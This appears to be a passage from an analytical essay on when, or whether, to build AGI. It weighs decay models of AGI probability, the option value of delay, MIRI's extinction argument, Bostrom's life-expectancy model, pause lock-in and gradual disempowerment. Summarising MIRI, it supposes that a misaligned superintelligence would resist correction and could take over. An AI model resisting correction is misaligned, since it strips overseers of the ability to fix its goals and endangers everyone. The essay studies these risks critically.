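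But the prediction assumes that the yearly chance of AGI stays at 5%. If a ban reduced it to 0.1%, the same as the chance of extinction, AGI would have only an even chance of coming first. And if the chance started at 5% and halved every year, the chance that anyone ever built AGI, leaving extinction aside, would be

1 − (0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …) ≈ 10%

Almost all of that 10% would come in the first few years. If AGI had not arrived by then, it probably never would.

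If the chance declines more slowly, from 5% in the first year to a half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third and so on, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, provided that humanity lasts forever. Yet the probability that it has arrived takes more than half a million years to reach 50%. In general, an event is certain to happen eventually only if its yearly chances add up to infinity, and even then it may not happen on any timescale that matters to people.

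Nobody knows how the yearly chance of AGI being built will change. It could rise as computing gets cheaper, as Bostrom's technological completion conjecture suggests. It could fall if governments enforced a ban more effectively each year, or if AI tools short of AGI met most of the demand. "Someone will build it eventually" is therefore a forecast about politics and economics over centuries. Even if it is correct, the date matters, because a long delay would leave time for a great deal of safety research. At a constant 5% a year, the cumulative odds pass 50% in the fourteenth year, while at 0.1% a year they take almost seven centuries.

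### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible decision. Someone who preserves a forest this year can still cut it down next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but can't restore it once it is cut down. The option to decide later has a value of its own, which people leave out when they compare only the average costs and benefits of acting today.

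Suppose that building AGI now has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 500. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so building it is better than never building it. But suppose people can also wait one period, and that waiting makes any later gain or loss worth only 0.9 times as much today.

| Choice | Worth today if AGI would be safe (90%) | Worth today if AGI would be disastrous (10%) | Expected value |
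|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, find out which it is, and build only if it is safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 90 | −450 | 36 |

Building now has a value of 40. Waiting has a value of 81 if it settles the question and 36 if we learn nothing. If the chance that waiting settles the question is s, its expected value is 36 + 45s, so waiting is better than building now when s is above about 9%.

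The information need not be perfect. Suppose people run a test that detects a disastrous system 80% of the time but fails 10% of safe ones, and they build only if the system passes. The expected value is 0.9 × (81 − 10), or about 64. This is less than 81, because the test sometimes blocks a safe system and sometimes passes a disastrous one, but still well above 40.

Waiting also has risks. If the delay carried a 7% chance of losing 500, for example in a pandemic that AGI would have prevented, waiting would be worth no more than building now, even if it settled the question completely. The argument over delay is largely about how much people would learn, what could go wrong in the meantime and how bad the irreversible loss would be.

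### The case for not building AGI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that the loss would be total and is very likely. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute says that if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Its argument runs:

1. AI won't stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days.
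2. Superintelligent AI will probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals will probably be the wrong ones, since developers don't know how to instil the right ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

If MIRI is right, people would have little time to correct a mistake. AI would pass quickly through the stage when they could still study and control it, and a superintelligence with its own goals would have reason to resist correction. In the example above, raising the chance of disaster from 10% to 95% changes the expected value of building now from 40 to −470.

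The first step is the best supported, because machines have often gone from below human ability to far above it. Games have clear rules and exact scores, though, and progress may be slower in areas without them. The third step is more controversial, since some researchers expect current training methods to improve enough. Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying on another occasion that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. But even a 10% risk would make waiting the better choice in the example, provided that people learned something.

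In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He wants governments to track the computing power used for AI and to make developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems. He would have companies build AI tools that people control instead. Like MIRI, Aguirre is not a fatalist, and the website for *Keep the Future Human* states that "AGI is not inevitable".

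*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Some opponents of a ban would rather wait for clearer evidence of danger, which makes sense if small accidents usually come before large ones and governments respond to them. But if the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it, people need to act on weaker evidence.

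### The cost of delay

Delaying AGI has drawbacks even if it makes AGI safer. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by taking longer to settle space. If ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety should take priority over speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Since 1% of a billion years is ten million years, he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

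That conclusion depends on counting the happiness of people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Bostrom noted that someone with this view should care much more about how fast technology develops, since people alive today may die of old age before its benefits arrive.

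He worked out this second view in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, instead of the usual comparison with Russian roulette. The average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

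(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

These figures compare launching immediately with never launching. If safety work reduces the risk over time, a short wait may be better than either. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly rate of death now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Bostrom shows that the delay that maximises life expectancy is

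t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths cost. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
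| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. With a starting risk of 10% and a yearly reduction of 10%, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause, usually for months or a few years. In one version of the model, developers keep testing the system and use the results to decide when to launch. Here too, waiting has option value, because the tests are useful only if a bad result can still stop the launch.

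The calculations don't fix a weakness in the surgery comparison. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. The people who would gain most from an early launch also differ from those who would lose most. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. A policy that maximises average life expectancy could therefore expose a healthy child to a large risk for someone else's benefit.

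Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, but expected people to quote it anyway as an argument for acceleration. Someone replied that the person-affecting view wasn't meant to be the whole truth, but could be part of a more complex view. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

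The best time to launch AGI depends heavily on whether the aim is civilisation's survival or the good of existing people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers survival alone, weighing the one-off risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that accumulate while people wait. Ord's estimates of existential risks other than AI total roughly 9% over a century, or about 0.1% a year. With that background risk, and an AGI risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for survival is about 38 years, when the risk at launch is just under 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, the best delay in Bostrom's model for existing people is 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%.

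Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait forever, because other disasters could happen first. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival would accept a larger risk. He warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because it may encourage such people to launch sooner.

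### When a pause becomes permanent

A ban on AGI could itself become a lock-in. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, and describes two ways it could happen unintentionally. People may keep postponing a frightening step while always intending to take it soon. Or each generation of leaders may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

The risk depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading lab pauses on its own, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could last much longer, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. Enforcing it might also require so much surveillance that it would help a future dictatorship. A looser agreement would avoid some of these dangers but might leave AI development to the least cooperative countries.

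In the earlier example, permanent refusal is worth 0, building now is worth 40, and waiting to settle the question is worth 81. Waiting therefore remains the better choice unless there is more than about a 51% chance that the pause would never end. A permanent ban would be a far greater loss if AGI could cure ageing or prevent extinction from other causes. But unlike extinction, a ban leaves people who can repeal it, break it or overthrow the government that enforces it. It would become a lock-in only if the enforcers could suppress all of these, and the most plausible way to do that is with very advanced AI.

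Some opponents of building AGI don't want to rule it out forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

### Whether people would resist a gradual loss of control

People might also gradually lose the power to choose. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment". As AI replaced people as workers, artists and officials, companies and governments would need them less and have less reason to serve them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a related scenario in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

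In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that these scenarios treat people as onlookers, with many feedback loops that make matters worse but hardly any in which people notice the problem and fight back. He points to English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

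He also thinks the conflict could start before AGI arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people expect superhuman AI and react strongly enough to redirect its development. The reaction to a prediction of AGI could then keep it from coming true. This is a useful correction to forecasts that extend current trends and assume nobody will respond to them.

But resistance has to succeed in time. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms spread anyway. The screenwriters won concessions because the studios needed scripts, but strikes lose their force when employers no longer need the strikers. Revolts are also less likely to succeed when the soldiers are machines that can't refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues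 make this point about AI-enhanced security forces, and Jedlička mentions it without showing why it is wrong.

Jedlička's examples therefore support the idea that resistance can work while people still have something to withhold. They give little reason to expect that people could regain control after losing most of their economic and military importance. He accepts that authorities could suppress an uprising and come out stronger, perhaps permanently. He describes his framework as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not to predict which will occur.

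### Whether intelligence shortens a species' survival

Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026) that general intelligence may itself endanger the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with varied diets, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Larger-brained mammals today are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

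People have invented nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer deadly pandemics. Klotz thinks intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the existence of the species that uses it, because the power to change the world grows faster than the ability to predict the results. If so, even a well-aligned AGI, one that reliably pursues human values, would carry the same danger.

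The comparison with horseshoe crabs is misleading because they are a group of related species, none of which has existed for 450 million years. *Homo sapiens* is one species, and mammal species typically last around a million years, so 300,000 years is not unusually short. Primates, also a group of species, have existed for more than 55 million years. Klotz acknowledges another problem, survivorship bias. The paper compares humans with the lineages that lasted longest, but many lineages without general intelligence died out.

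Other traits besides intelligence can probably endanger the species that have them. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz gives as an example of persistence, filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago. They survived even though the oxygen was poisonous to much of the life of the time and, many scientists think, helped to cause an ice age that covered most of the planet.

The evidence also includes only one species with general intelligence, and it hasn't yet destroyed itself, so we can't estimate how often such species do. Klotz concludes only that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. That is reasonable, but the risks of AI would justify this requirement without any fossil evidence.

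Klotz considers the most compelling objection to be that intelligent species can prevent extinctions. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a first step towards deflecting a dangerous one. Klotz replies that people create new dangers faster than they learn to control them. Ord's estimates fit this reply. He puts the existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the total risk, nearly all of it from human activity, at about 1 in 6. Deflecting asteroids would therefore remove very little of the total risk. But people, unlike the horseshoe crab, can reduce the human-made part, because it depends on what they build and how carefully they build it.
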